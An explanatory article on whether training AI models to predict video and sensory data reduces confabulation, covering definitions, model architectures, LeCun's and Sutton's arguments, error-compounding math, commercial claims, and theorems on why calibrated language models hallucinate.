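# Does learning to predict video and other sensory data make AI models confabulate less?

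## What do confabulation and sensory prediction mean?

An AI model confabulates when it presents a fluent, specific output as true without an adequate basis for it. For example, a chatbot might cite a court ruling that doesn't exist and give a date and a judge's name for it. Most of the technical literature calls this hallucination. Sensory prediction is a way of training a model on recordings from a camera or a robot's sensors. Developers withhold part of each recording, often the part that comes next, and adjust the model until it fills in the missing part well.

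Many researchers and companies expect models trained to predict video and other sensory data to confabulate less than models trained to predict text. How to test this depends on the kind of model, its output, and what counts as confabulation.

### Why some authors prefer "confabulation"

The word "confabulation" comes from psychiatry. People with dementia or Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder, sometimes fill gaps in memory with false details. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* explains that they don't intend to deceive and typically believe what they say. A hallucination, by contrast, is a sensory experience without an external stimulus. In *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) argue that "hallucination" misdescribes a language model because the model has no sensory experience. They concede, in a table of pros and cons, that "confabulation" is less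 familiar and less evocative.

*Confabulation* (2024) calls both "confabulation" and "hallucination" anthropomorphizing analogies borrowed from psychiatry. According to *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data*, "hallucination" was originally a positive term for image models that added plausible detail to low-resolution pictures of faces, which was what their users wanted.

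The argument that AI models can't hallucinate because they lack senses is weaker for models that receive camera images, since a model that reports a nonexistent bench does somewhat resemble a hallucinating patient. But "confabulation" still has the advantage of describing any output that lacks a basis, whether it is a sentence, a description of a photograph or a predicted video frame. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the US standards body NIST, also uses the word broadly. It applies the word to false content that a system presents confidently, and to output that diverges from the input or contradicts the system's earlier statements.

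Some researchers define confabulation more narrowly, and their definitions conflict. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* reserves the word for claims that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked about the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gives the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one, even though the instructions are identical. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) ask a model each question in up to 30 paraphrases, with varied instructions and sampling settings. If any attempt recovers the right answer, they call the original mistake a "semantic illusion". They call it a confabulation only if every attempt yields a confident wrong answer. By that definition, the sotorasib mistake would not be a confabulation,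 because the model sometimes answers correctly. The broad definition at the start of this section covers both kinds of mistake.

### Three failures under one name

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how researchers differ on what counts as a hallucination. A model receives a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, it answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries would mark this as a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who studies general knowledge would mark it correct.

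Their remedy is to make the standard of truth explicit. An evaluation has to name a reference world $W$ (a document, a photograph, the real world) and a policy $P$ for settling conflicts between sources. Each claim $c$ in the output, given the input $x$, then gets one of three values:

$$T_{W,P}(x,c) \in \{\text{true},\ \text{false},\ \text{unknown}\}$$

The output hallucinates if at least one of its claims comes out false. Changing $W$ changes the verdict, which is what happened to Holmes.

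An input-faithfulness error is a mismatch between a model's output and the input it was shown. For example, a model might mention a fork when describing a photo of a breakfast table that has a plate and a mug but no fork. *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts such mistakes about images into absent objects, wrong attributes (calling blossoms pink when they are another colour) and wrong relations (saying people are watching a woman when they aren't).

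A factual error is a false statement about the world that the model couldn't have checked against its input. In an example also from Liu and colleagues, a model is asked who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and names Haruki Murakami instead of Jon Fosse. The question came with no document or picture, so the model had only its training to draw on. Factual errors and confabulations overlap, but they aren't the same. A model that repeats a common misconception from its training text has learned something false rather than made something up, but a benchmark that only counts wrong answers doesn't distinguish the two.

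Failure to abstain is giving a specific answer when the model should have declined or expressed doubt. For example, a user shows a model a photo of a friend's dog and asks for the dog's name, and the model answers "Max", though nothing in the photo or the training data indicates the name. The answer is a confabulation because it has no basis, but a truth-based score would count it as a success if the dog happened to be called Max. A related term, calibration, means how closely a model's confidence, stated or internal, matches how often it is right.

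These failures do not necessarily increase or decrease together. A clearer view of the breakfast table could show whether there is a fork on it, but it contains no information about the Nobel Prize. Liu and colleagues point out that a model with a poor internal picture of the world can avoid false statements by abstaining, and that a model with an excellent one can still overclaim when it sees only part of the scene.

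Published hallucination rates often combine different kinds of failure. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 first authors of such papers. Twenty-three thought researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four reported having done so. A falling hallucination rate may therefore mean that a model has learned more facts, interprets its input more accurately, or answers "I don't know" more often.

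### What each kind of model takes in and puts out

| Model | Takes in | Puts out | Training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token text model | The text so far | A probability for each possible next token | Predict the next token in existing text |
| Video generator | A text prompt, sometimes an image | A video clip | Recover clean video from a noisy version |
| Latent predictor (JEPA) | Video with patches hidden | Feature vectors for the hidden patches | Match the features of the complete video |
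| Action-conditioned world model | Recent observations and proposed actions | Future frames, or their features | Match what the recording shows after the action |
| Vision-language model (VLM) | Images or video, plus text | Text | Predict the text that accompanies the image |
| Vision-language-action model (VLA) | Camera images, an instruction, usually the robot's own state | Robot movements | Reproduce recorded robot movements |

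A text model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and training raises the probability of the token that came next in the training text. Developers then usually train the model further on example answers and on human preferences. To write an answer, the system picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats.

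Most video generators start from noise. *Generated Video Gets Real(er)* describes how developers trained the original version of OpenAI's Sora. They used an encoder to compress video into tokens, added noise to the tokens, and trained the model to restore them with the help of a caption. To generate a video, the model starts with pure noise and a prompt. Systems of this type process the whole clip at once, as MIT's *Hybrid AI model crafts smooth, high-quality videos in seconds* explains, although some newer ones generate frame by frame.

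A latent predictor skips the picture. JEPA stands for joint embedding predictive architecture, and the best-known video version is Meta's V-JEPA 2, which Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained on more than a million hours of internet video. The procedure hides patches of a clip $y$ to make a masked clip $x$. An encoder $E_\theta$ turns the visible patches into feature vectors, lists of numbers that summarize them. A predictor $P_\phi$ then estimates the feature vectors of the hidden patches, and training minimizes the distance

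$$\lVert P_\phi(\Delta_y, E_\theta(x)) - \mathrm{sg}(E_{\bar\theta}(y)) \rVert_1$$

Here $\Delta_y$ marks where the hidden patches are, and $E_{\bar\theta}$ is a slowly updated copy of the encoder that processes the full clip. The "sg" stops training from adjusting that copy directly. Without such precautions, the encoder could produce the same vector for every video, which would make prediction perfect but useless. Because the target is a summary, the model can ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact position of each blade of grass. But people can't spot an invented object by looking at a feature vector, so researchers have to attach a classifier, a planner or a language model and test that.

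An action-conditioned world model adds a "what if". With the present moment as time 0, the task that *DriftWorld* (2026) sets its model comes to this:

$$\text{past } (o_{-F}, \dots, o_0) \ \text{ and plan } (a_0, \dots, a_{T-1}) \ \xrightarrow{\ \mathcal{W}\ } \ \text{future } (\hat{o}_1, \dots, \hat{o}_T)$$

The model $\mathcal{W}$ takes observations $o$ up to the present and a sequence of proposed actions $a$, and predicts the next $T$ observations, which may be images or features. Assran and colleagues built V-JEPA 2-AC, which predicts features, by training a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video.

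To predict further ahead, a model uses a rollout, in which its own output becomes its next input. In *HaWMPO* (2026), a robot-training system, the world model takes eight actions as input and generates eight frames. It then uses the last four frames as context for the next eight. After a few rounds, the model is predicting mostly from its own earlier output, so errors can accumulate.

"World model" also has looser meanings. Angjoo Kanazawa, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says in Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models* that a language model "already has a very good world model" in some sense. *From language models to world models* (Chatellier, 2026) uses the term more strictly and excludes video generators such as Sora, because the finished clip is fixed and no one can try a different action in it. The narrow meaning, a model that predicts the next state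 of an environment from the present one and usually an action, is the easiest to test, because one can carry out the action and compare the result with the prediction.

### Receiving images is different from predicting them

VLMs are the models that most people meet when they upload a photo to a chatbot. A vision encoder converts the image into tokens, a connector translates those into a form that the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. It would be natural to suppose that such a model has learned to predict what things look like. Mostly it hasn't. Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues (2026), in *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report*, spell out the standard arrangement: the model generates only text, and developers mask the image tokens out of the training loss, the number that training tries to reduce. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language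 Models* (2026) writes that loss as

$$L = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{i=1}^{|\mathcal{A}|} \log p_\theta(t_i \mid \mathcal{A}_{<i}, X)$$

where $X$ contains the image and the prompt, and $t_i$ is the $i$-th token of the answer $\mathcal{A}$. The sum runs over the answer alone. Suppose the photo shows a mug with a chipped handle and the training caption is "a mug on a table". Losing track of the chip costs the model nothing.

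The vision encoder has usually been trained earlier, often by matching images to captions, as with the widely used encoders CLIP and SigLIP. So a VLM can be very good at answering questions about pictures without ever being trained to predict them.

Some models, however, learn to predict visual tokens as well as text. Kan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) object in *VIVAS* that ordinary training treats images as "passive conditioning inputs". They add 150,000 visual tokens to the text vocabulary and train their model to predict both kinds, giving the visual part of the loss half weight. *Youtu-VL* (2026) takes a similar approach. Such models are useful here because their builders can turn visual prediction on or off without changing the rest.

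*Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) describes how VLAs are usually built, by fine-tuning a pretrained VLM to output robot actions, typically in short chunks. The camera feed is again an input, and the training target is the robot's recorded movements. A growing number of these systems also predict future observations, and models that generate actions and observations together are called world-action models. Whether a robot model counts as a sensory predictor therefore depends on what it is trained to predict, not on whether the robot has cameras.

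### When a wrong video is a confabulation

An invented scene becomes a confabulation when it is offered as a record or a forecast. A video of a dragon over Paris is not an error if someone asked for one, and NIST notes that inventing non-factual content can be the desired behaviour for audio, images and video. But if a robot's planner uses a world model to predict what will happen when the arm pushes a glass, and the model renders the glass sliding safely to a stop when in reality it would tip over, that rollout amounts to a false statement. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) similarly defines hallucination in world models as output that is fluent and visually plausible "yet decoupled from reality", and notes that planners act on such rollouts directly.

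Models that predict sensory data also make the kinds of errors described earlier. In one of Hansen and Wang's examples, a model receives an unfamiliar maze and reconstructs it with the walls of a different maze from its training data, which is an input-faithfulness error. In another, the ball in the video game Pong teleports back into play after a point, which is the visual counterpart of a factual error. It is harder to find an equivalent of abstention, because a world model asked for eight frames returns eight frames with no indication of uncertainty. In *HaWMPO*, a separate component has to estimate how reliable the frames are.

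Scientific American's article opens with an AI-generated video in which a dog runs behind a love seat and loses its collar. If the clip was meant only as entertainment, the missing collar is a defect but not a confabulation, because nobody presented the clip as fact. The error is still evidence about how well the model predicts.

### Three questions to test

The expectation that sensory prediction reduces confabulation divides into three claims, each open to its own kind of test. Does training on sensory prediction make less often fabricated:

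- (a) the sensory predictions themselves, meaning generated frames, predicted features and rollouts;
- (b) statements about scenes that the model can see;
- (c) statements about anything else, such as history, medicine or law?

To test (a), researchers can compare a prediction with what the camera went on to record, or run the same actions in a simulator or on a robot. Text models produce no frames, so the useful comparisons are with reality and between sensory predictors trained in different ways. For (b) and (c), the cleanest test compares two models of the same size, trained on the same text and images, only one of which also learns to predict sensory data. Both models answer the same questions, with a picture for (b) and without one for (c). The test has to count refusals separately from wrong answers, because a model that declines half the questions will make fewer false statements whether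 or not it has learned anything from video.

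## Why is sensory prediction expected to help?

The best-known advocate of sensory prediction is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist before leaving to found AMI Labs. In 2023 he and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, disagreed publicly about how to stop models from hallucinating. According to Turing Post, Sutskever expected training on human feedback to solve the problem eventually, while LeCun thought the models' underlying architecture had to change. LeCun (2023) also wrote that AI systems ultimately need grounding in reality, not only in language.

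LeCun and others give four separate reasons for that answer, and someone can accept one of them without the rest.

### Text leaves out what everyone knows

People rarely write down what happens to a full cup when someone tugs the tablecloth, because readers already know. A model trained only on text therefore has gaps in what it learns about the physical world, and since it always has to produce a next word, it fills them with whatever sounds likely. Training on video of many such events should leave fewer gaps to fill by guessing.

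LeCun backs this up with a comparison of data volumes, which he worked through in a 2024 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. A large language model trained on about $10^{13}$ tokens of two bytes each, or $2 \times 10^{13}$ bytes. Someone reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to get through that. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun put the flow through the optic nerve at 20 megabytes per second:

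$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600\ \text{s} \times 2 \times 10^{7}\ \text{bytes/s} \approx 10^{15}\ \text{bytes}$$

On these figures, the child has taken in about 50 times as much data as the language model. Fei-Fei Li, founder of the world-model company World Labs, similarly contrasts language models, which learn the statistics of text, with world models, which learn "the statistical structure of space and time" (essay quoted in Fortune, 2026).

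By 2026, LeCun's estimate no longer gave a factor of 50. In *AI for the Real World*, speaking to Gamble, whose firm has invested in AMI Labs, he assumed that each of the million or so nerve fibres from each eye carries one byte per second. That gives about $10^{14}$ bytes, roughly as much as the text used to train a modern language model. He still drew the same conclusion, and *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), reporting from a Paris conference in July, shows that he still uses the example of the four-year-old in public.

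Byte counts are a weak measure of information. Fridman objected that language is already compressed, so a byte of text may carry more knowledge than a byte of video. LeCun agreed, but replied that a model needs redundancy to discover structure by prediction, and that video has far more of it. That is a good reason to train on video, but it also weakens the comparison, because highly redundant data contain much less information than their size suggests.

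Sensory data also covers different subjects from text, and $10^{15}$ bytes of kitchens and playgrounds contain nothing about the Nobel Prize. So the argument supports claim (a), about sensory predictions, and gives some support to claim (b), about visible scenes, but it gives little reason to expect better answers about history or law. LeCun doesn't deny that text models are good at storing that kind of knowledge. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he objects that developers can train a model on common questions but can never cover the endless supply of rare ones, where "you get nonsense." Video models can also fail on rare cases, as in the example of the maze that came back with another maze's walls.

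### Small errors add up

When Fridman asked why language models hallucinate, LeCun talked about how they write. They are autoregressive, meaning that each token depends on the ones already written. A Japanese web page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs always err"), reproduces the 2023 thread in which he put the point as a formula. Let $e$ be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. The answer survives its first token with probability $1-e$, its first two with probability $(1-e)^2$, and all $n$ with probability

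$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

With $e = 0.01$ and $n = 100$, this is $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. A model that gets 99% of its tokens right would produce a correct 100-token answer only 37% of the time, and a correct 500-token answer less than 1% of the time. Better training lowers $e$, but that only delays the decline. At $e = 0.001$, the probability of a correct answer falls to 37% at 1,000 tokens instead of 100.

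The algebra is correct, but it depends on three assumptions, which Miranda (2026) lists in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*: every token has the same risk of error, errors are independent of each other, and no error can be repaired. LeCun himself told Fridman that independence is "a very strong assumption".

Equal risk is implausible. In "The capital of France is Paris", the word "of" was never in much danger. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, split an answer into $k$ key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, and $n-k$ easy ones:

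$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

They cite an estimate that about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend strongly on distant context. If every token in a 100-token answer carries a 1% risk of error, the whole answer is correct 37% of the time. If only 9 tokens carry that risk and the others almost none, it is correct 91% of the time. They also expect the number of these high-risk tokens, $k$, to grow more slowly than the length of the text, though they concede that nobody has yet measured these quantities together on one benchmark.

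Models can also repair errors. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, gave a small Llama 3 model the opening "Mark Zuckerberg is the CEO of Apple". The model continued with "Wait, no that's not true" and named Facebook, although in other attempts it carried on with the wrong company. A commenter in *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* thinks this kind of revision defeats the argument, since a model working step by step can write down a wrong answer and then correct it. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) excludes such repairs by assuming that later tokens never bring a wrong text closer to a right one.

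Miranda suggests a model with two states, on track and off track. Suppose that at each token, an answer goes off track with probability $e$ if it is on track, and returns with probability $r$ if it is off track. As the answer gets longer, the chance that it is on track at a given token approaches $r/(e+r)$, which is 91% when $e = 0.01$ and $r = 0.1$. Recovery is easiest with a strict checker, such as software that verifies each step of a mathematical proof. A made-up court ruling has no such checker unless someone connects the model to a legal database.

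But if errors aren't independent, one error can also make later ones more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes tests in which researchers gave models the plan and the knowledge for a long task, so that they only had to carry it out. The models made more mistakes when their earlier mistakes were in the context. Larger models had the same weakness, though letting a model reason before it answered reduced it.

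The formula also explains too little about confabulation. The answer "Haruki Murakami" is only a few tokens long, so at $e = 0.01$ it should be right more than 95% of the time. It was wrong because the model lacked the fact or failed to retrieve it, not because errors had built up over a long text. Arbuzov and colleagues similarly distinguish slips of reasoning from missing knowledge. Taking a majority vote over many attempts corrects slips, which differ from one attempt to the next, but doesn't help when the model lacks the knowledge, because every attempt then fails in the same way.

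The formula also doesn't favour video over text, because it describes a world model's rollout equally well, with frames in place of tokens. Sawtell-Rickson makes this point against LeCun, but allows that a model that predicts over several timescales might accumulate less error. A robot does have the advantage that it can look again after each movement and start a new rollout from a real image. That advantage comes from using a camera during the task, and a text model that looks things up as it writes gets something similar.

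In the 2023 thread, LeCun proposed making language models non-autoregressive while keeping them fluent. He described one design to Fridman in which the system searches for an abstract "thought" that scores well as an answer to the prompt, and only then turns it into words. Such a system could train on text alone. Most video generators already produce a whole clip at once, so they avoid this kind of compounding whether or not their physics is right. The argument is therefore about how a model produces its output, and has little bearing on what the model should learn from.

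### Reality corrects a wrong prediction

Many people believe that heavy objects fall faster than light ones, and a text model gets a better training score for predicting that claim where someone has written it. A video model gets a worse score for predicting that a bowling ball will land well before a tennis ball dropped at the same time, because the recording shows them landing almost together.

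Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), made the general version of this argument in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, titled *Richard Sutton*. He said that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. Someone who predicts an event can compare the prediction with what happens, so "there's ground truth." In a conversation, he argued, the model gets no information about what it should have said.

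Patel objected that a text model also makes a prediction, of the next token, and is corrected when it is wrong. Sutton answered that the next token is what the model should say, "not what the world will give them in response". In training, though, a text model does have a ground truth, which is the token that came next in the document. Sutton's point still partly holds, because that token only shows what was written, and a model that predicts it perfectly can repeat the document's mistakes.

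Patel also pointed to models that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad after reinforcement learning that rewarded them for solving problems. Sutton replied that mathematics consists of computing consequences, whereas "The empirical world has to be learned." The example still shows that a language model can get corrections from something other than human prose, at least where a computer can check the answer.

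Sutton also wants a system that acts, sees the result and keeps learning for as long as it runs, and most sensory predictors don't do all of this. A model that trains on internet video and then stops learning has seen the results of other people's actions. Its footage may also include special effects and misleading edits. An action-conditioned world model comes closer because its training data pair actions with results, but it too usually stops learning before anyone uses it.

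LeCun also expects little from predicting pixels. He told Fridman that his group had tried for about ten years to learn good representations from video that way and had failed. If a camera pans across a room, no model can work out what the painting on the unseen wall looks like, but a pixel predictor has to draw something. This is the part of LeCun's case most directly relevant to confabulation, because a latent predictor (JEPA) doesn't have to produce details it has no basis for. However, when someone connects the predictor to a language model and asks what the painting shows, the system is again being asked for those details.

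### Animals learn this way

LeCun says that cats and dogs, which have no language, understand the physical world better than any language model does. Babies spend their first months mostly watching, and learn a lot about objects and gravity before they can talk. A 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice. Sutton's example is squirrels, which learn about their surroundings without schooling. He told Patel that understanding a squirrel would get us most of the way to understanding human intelligence, and called language "a small veneer on the surface".

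Patel replied with an example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. People in the Arctic learn how to find, kill and safely prepare a seal by copying their elders, who copied theirs, rather than working it out alone. Sutton accepted the example but thought imitation was a small addition to trial and error.

Animals are good evidence that a learner can acquire physical skill and a working model of its surroundings without text. But an animal such as a squirrel never asserts anything, so it can't show that such a learner makes truthful statements. People, who do make statements, confabulate despite a lifetime of sensory experience.

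### How the hope entered business

AMI Labs closed a $1.03 billion seed round in March 2026 at a pre-money valuation of $3.5 billion, according to HLTH's *AMI and Nabla Advance ‘World Models’ to Power Agentic Healthcare AI* (2026). The company's December 2025 investor presentation, *Enabling the Next AI Revolution*, promises systems that understand the physical world, remember, plan, and are "controllable and safe", but it doesn't mention hallucination.

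The link to hallucination comes from AMI Labs' partner Nabla, which sells software that listens to medical consultations and drafts the clinical notes. When Nabla (2025) announced the exclusive partnership on 18 December, it listed hallucinations first among the "structural constraints" of language models and presented world models as the next major shift, enabling "Deterministic, auditable decision-making". Nabla doesn't say that world models won't hallucinate, though a reader could easily conclude that, and it gives no test results. It expects world models to "complement today's LLMs", which would presumably still write the notes.

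Nabla's follow-up in March, *AMI Raises $1.03B to Build World Models* (2026), makes the fuller promise of "Safe, deterministic, auditable decision-making" and no longer mentions hallucinations. Nabla and AMI Labs are closely tied, since LeCun has invested in Nabla and its co-founder Alex LeBrun became chief executive of AMI Labs while remaining Nabla's chairman.

None of the three adjectives implies that a system's output is true. A deterministic system gives the same output for the same input, so it could make the same error every time, such as adding an allergy the patient never mentioned. An auditable system lets someone trace how the allergy got there, but this helps only once someone has reason to look.

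LeCun's safety claim is mostly about planning. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that are safe "by design" and "not by fine-tuning". In his design, roughly, a planner proposes sequences of actions, a world model predicts where each would lead, and the planner searches for the one whose predicted outcome best meets its goals and safety limits. His reason, quoted in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), is that acting without being able to predict the consequences "might be dangerous".

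That is a sensible reason to build world models. It makes safety depend on claim (a), since a planner with a bad world model can choose actions that stay within its limits in the predicted future but break them in reality. In his conversation with Gamble, LeCun gives the medical example of planning treatment to control a patient's blood sugar. A system could plan that treatment well while the language model used alongside it misreports what the patient said.

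### What sceptics dispute

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* that "world model" is a buzzword without an agreed definition, and LeCun has lately called it a buzzword too. Mitchell borrows a scale of models from the MIT researcher Jacob Andreas, with the solar system as the example. A look-up table holds fixed answers. A map shows which planet is closest to the sun. An orrery, a clockwork model with moving planets, also shows where they will be tomorrow. Only a simulator can show what would happen to Earth's orbit if the sun were 5% heavier. It is therefore better to ask which questions a system's model can be used to answer than whether the system has a world model.

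Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, discusses OthelloGPT, a small model that researchers trained on 20 million sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Although the model was never shown a board, simple classifiers could read the contents of each square from its internal activity with 99.5% accuracy. This suggests that a model can learn more about an unseen world from symbols than the argument from missing information implies. Other researchers then found that the model seemed to track the board with a large collection of local rules, each covering a few squares, rather than one general procedure. Mitchell concludes that there isn't yet strong evidence for abstract world models in language models. The same doubt applies to models trained on video. Such a model could predict thousands of falling objects correctly from rules about how cups and balls usually look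 as they fall, but fail on an unfamiliar kind of object.

The two sides debated at New York University on 24 March 2023, in an event the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness announced as *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?* LeCun, the cognitive scientist Brenden Lake and the philosopher Jacob Browning argued yes. The philosopher David Chalmers, the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick and the psychologist Gary Lupyan argued no. LeCun's formula comes from his opening statement. The debate was about meaning and understanding, though, and a system could fully understand a sentence and still assert it when it is false.

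In *Do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*, Chalmers (2023) granted that a system without senses couldn't fully understand redness or how to ride a bicycle, but thought it could still reason about mathematics, itself, and what the outside world might be like. He also suggested that if sensing raises thinking to a new level, models that take in images should beat text-only models at tasks that involve only text. In the results available at the time, they sometimes did slightly better and sometimes no better. But those models received images as input, so the comparison doesn't test whether training a model to predict images would help more.

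## Why do predictive models make things up?

Training a model to predict images instead of words will reduce confabulation only if predicting words helps cause it. The leading theory, from the computer scientists Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, is instead that any model that predicts its training data well will produce some false statements, even if the data contain none, because predicting well means giving some probability to things the model has never seen.

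### Facts without a pattern

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, use the example of a sentence reporting that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. Nothing else in the training data would let a model work out whether that is true. They call such facts arbitrary, unlike systematic facts such as 572 < 120523, which follow from a rule a model can learn. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful, but a model that writes whole sentences of this kind will mostly write false ones, because the false sentences it could write vastly outnumber the true ones.

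How often a model makes things up depends on how many facts are missing from its training data. A method devised by Alan Turing and published by I. J. Good in 1953 estimates this from the data. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. Then roughly 20% of further birthday statements from the same source will be about someone new. Facts that appear only once were nearly left out of the corpus, so their number indicates how many others were left out altogether.

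The model may well memorize the 200 birthdays it saw once. Its errors are about the people it never saw. To match the source, it has to make about 20% of its birthday statements about these people. For each of them, 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong, so nearly all of these statements are false.

The simplest version of their bound holds with at least 99% probability:

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \widehat{MF} - \text{Mis} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

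$n$ is the number of training documents, and $\widehat{MF}$ is the number of facts that appear in exactly one of them, divided by $n$. "Mis" measures how far the model is from being calibrated. In a calibrated model, the statements produced with any given probability $z$ also have an average frequency of $z$ in the source. The third term compares the number of true statements with the number of equally plausible false ones, and it is tiny for lunches or citations. The last term shrinks as the training set grows.

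A calibrated model's minimum error rate depends on the kind of fact. In Kalai and Vempala's hypothetical example, half of all posts about who ate what appear only once in the training data, so a calibrated model would get about half of such statements wrong. But authors, publishers and indexes mention each book or article in many places, so the theory gives no statistical reason for models to invent references, even though invented references are among the most notorious confabulations. Kalai and Vempala suggest other causes for these, such as a model being too small to store all its training data.

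### Writing a true statement is at least as hard as recognizing one

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, generalize this result by turning a model into a judge. Take a set of plausible statements, some valid ($\mathcal{V}$) and some errors ($\mathcal{E}$). Half the test items come from the training distribution $p$, which contains only valid statements, and the other half are errors picked at random. The judge accepts a statement $x$ if the model's probability for it, $\hat p(x)$, exceeds $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. If the judge is wrong on a share $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ of the items ("iiv" stands for "Is it valid?"), then the share of errors among the statements the model generates is at least

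$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

where $\delta$ is a minimal measure of miscalibration: the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted statements and the total that the data give them.

The judge can fail by accepting false statements or by rejecting true ones. The model gives each false statement the judge accepts a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so if the judge accepts a tenth of the false statements, the model generates those at least 10% of the time. The model gives very little probability to the true statements the judge rejects. But a calibrated model has to put as much total probability on all the rejected statements as the data do, so the rest goes to false ones. The factor of 2 appears because true and false statements each make up half the test.

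Models rarely make spelling mistakes because a judge can learn to spot them, but no judge could pick out the birthday of a person it has never encountered. Training also keeps $\delta$ small. The usual training objective, cross-entropy, penalizes a model for giving low probability to what the data contain, and Kalai and colleagues show that a model with a large $\delta$ could still lower its penalty with a simple rescaling of its probabilities.

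Their 2025 version of the birthday result also covers questions and the answer "I don't know". Let $N$ be the number of training examples and $\text{sr}$, the singleton rate, the share of them that give the only answer in the data to their question. Let $m$ be the number of possible wrong answers to whichever question has the fewest. With at least 99% probability,

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

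With 100 million birthday examples, 20 million of them singletons, and 364 wrong dates per person, a perfectly calibrated model has an error rate of at least $0.20 - 0.005 - 0.015 = 18\%$. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20% in this case, so the 18% bound is close to what is achievable. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

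The proof concerns the probabilities of whole statements, so the floor is the same whether a model produces one word at a time or everything at once. Replacing autoregressive generation, as LeCun proposes, would therefore not remove the floor, provided the new design still learned to match its training data.

### How much the theorems assume

Kalai and Vempala assume a world that doesn't change, independent training documents with at most one fact each, and no false statements in the data. These assumptions mostly make the model's task easier, so real error rates should be higher. They also make a stronger assumption, called regularity. In its strict form, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, given the training data. That is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but not for the lunches of someone who eats the same thing every day. Kalai and Vempala relax this assumption somewhat,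 and they accept that a model might hallucinate less if many people's meals were predictable.

The theorems also leave a way out, which is to stop matching the data. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no false statements, and neither does a question-and-answer database attached to a calculator that declines everything else. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether giving up calibration would be enough. In Kalai and Vempala's framework, it isn't. Let $g(U)$ be the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data, $|U|$ the number of such statements, and $K$ the largest possible number of true statements. The expected rate of hallucination is then at least

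$$g(U)\left(1 - \frac{K}{|U|}\right)$$

If there are at most a million true statements and a trillion unseen ones, then on average at most about one in a million of the new statements the model generates is true. This holds whether the model spreads its probability over many statements or concentrates it on a few, since it has no information about which are true.

That result is less drastic than it sounds. Das and Srivastava point out that the framework has no notion of meaning, so by its definition a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something that Wikipedia doesn't contain. Even a correct sum would count as a hallucination if nobody had written it down. Regularity means the model can't learn a rule that separates true sums from false ones. They suggest that feedback on a model's output could reduce hallucination without stopping the model from producing new statements.

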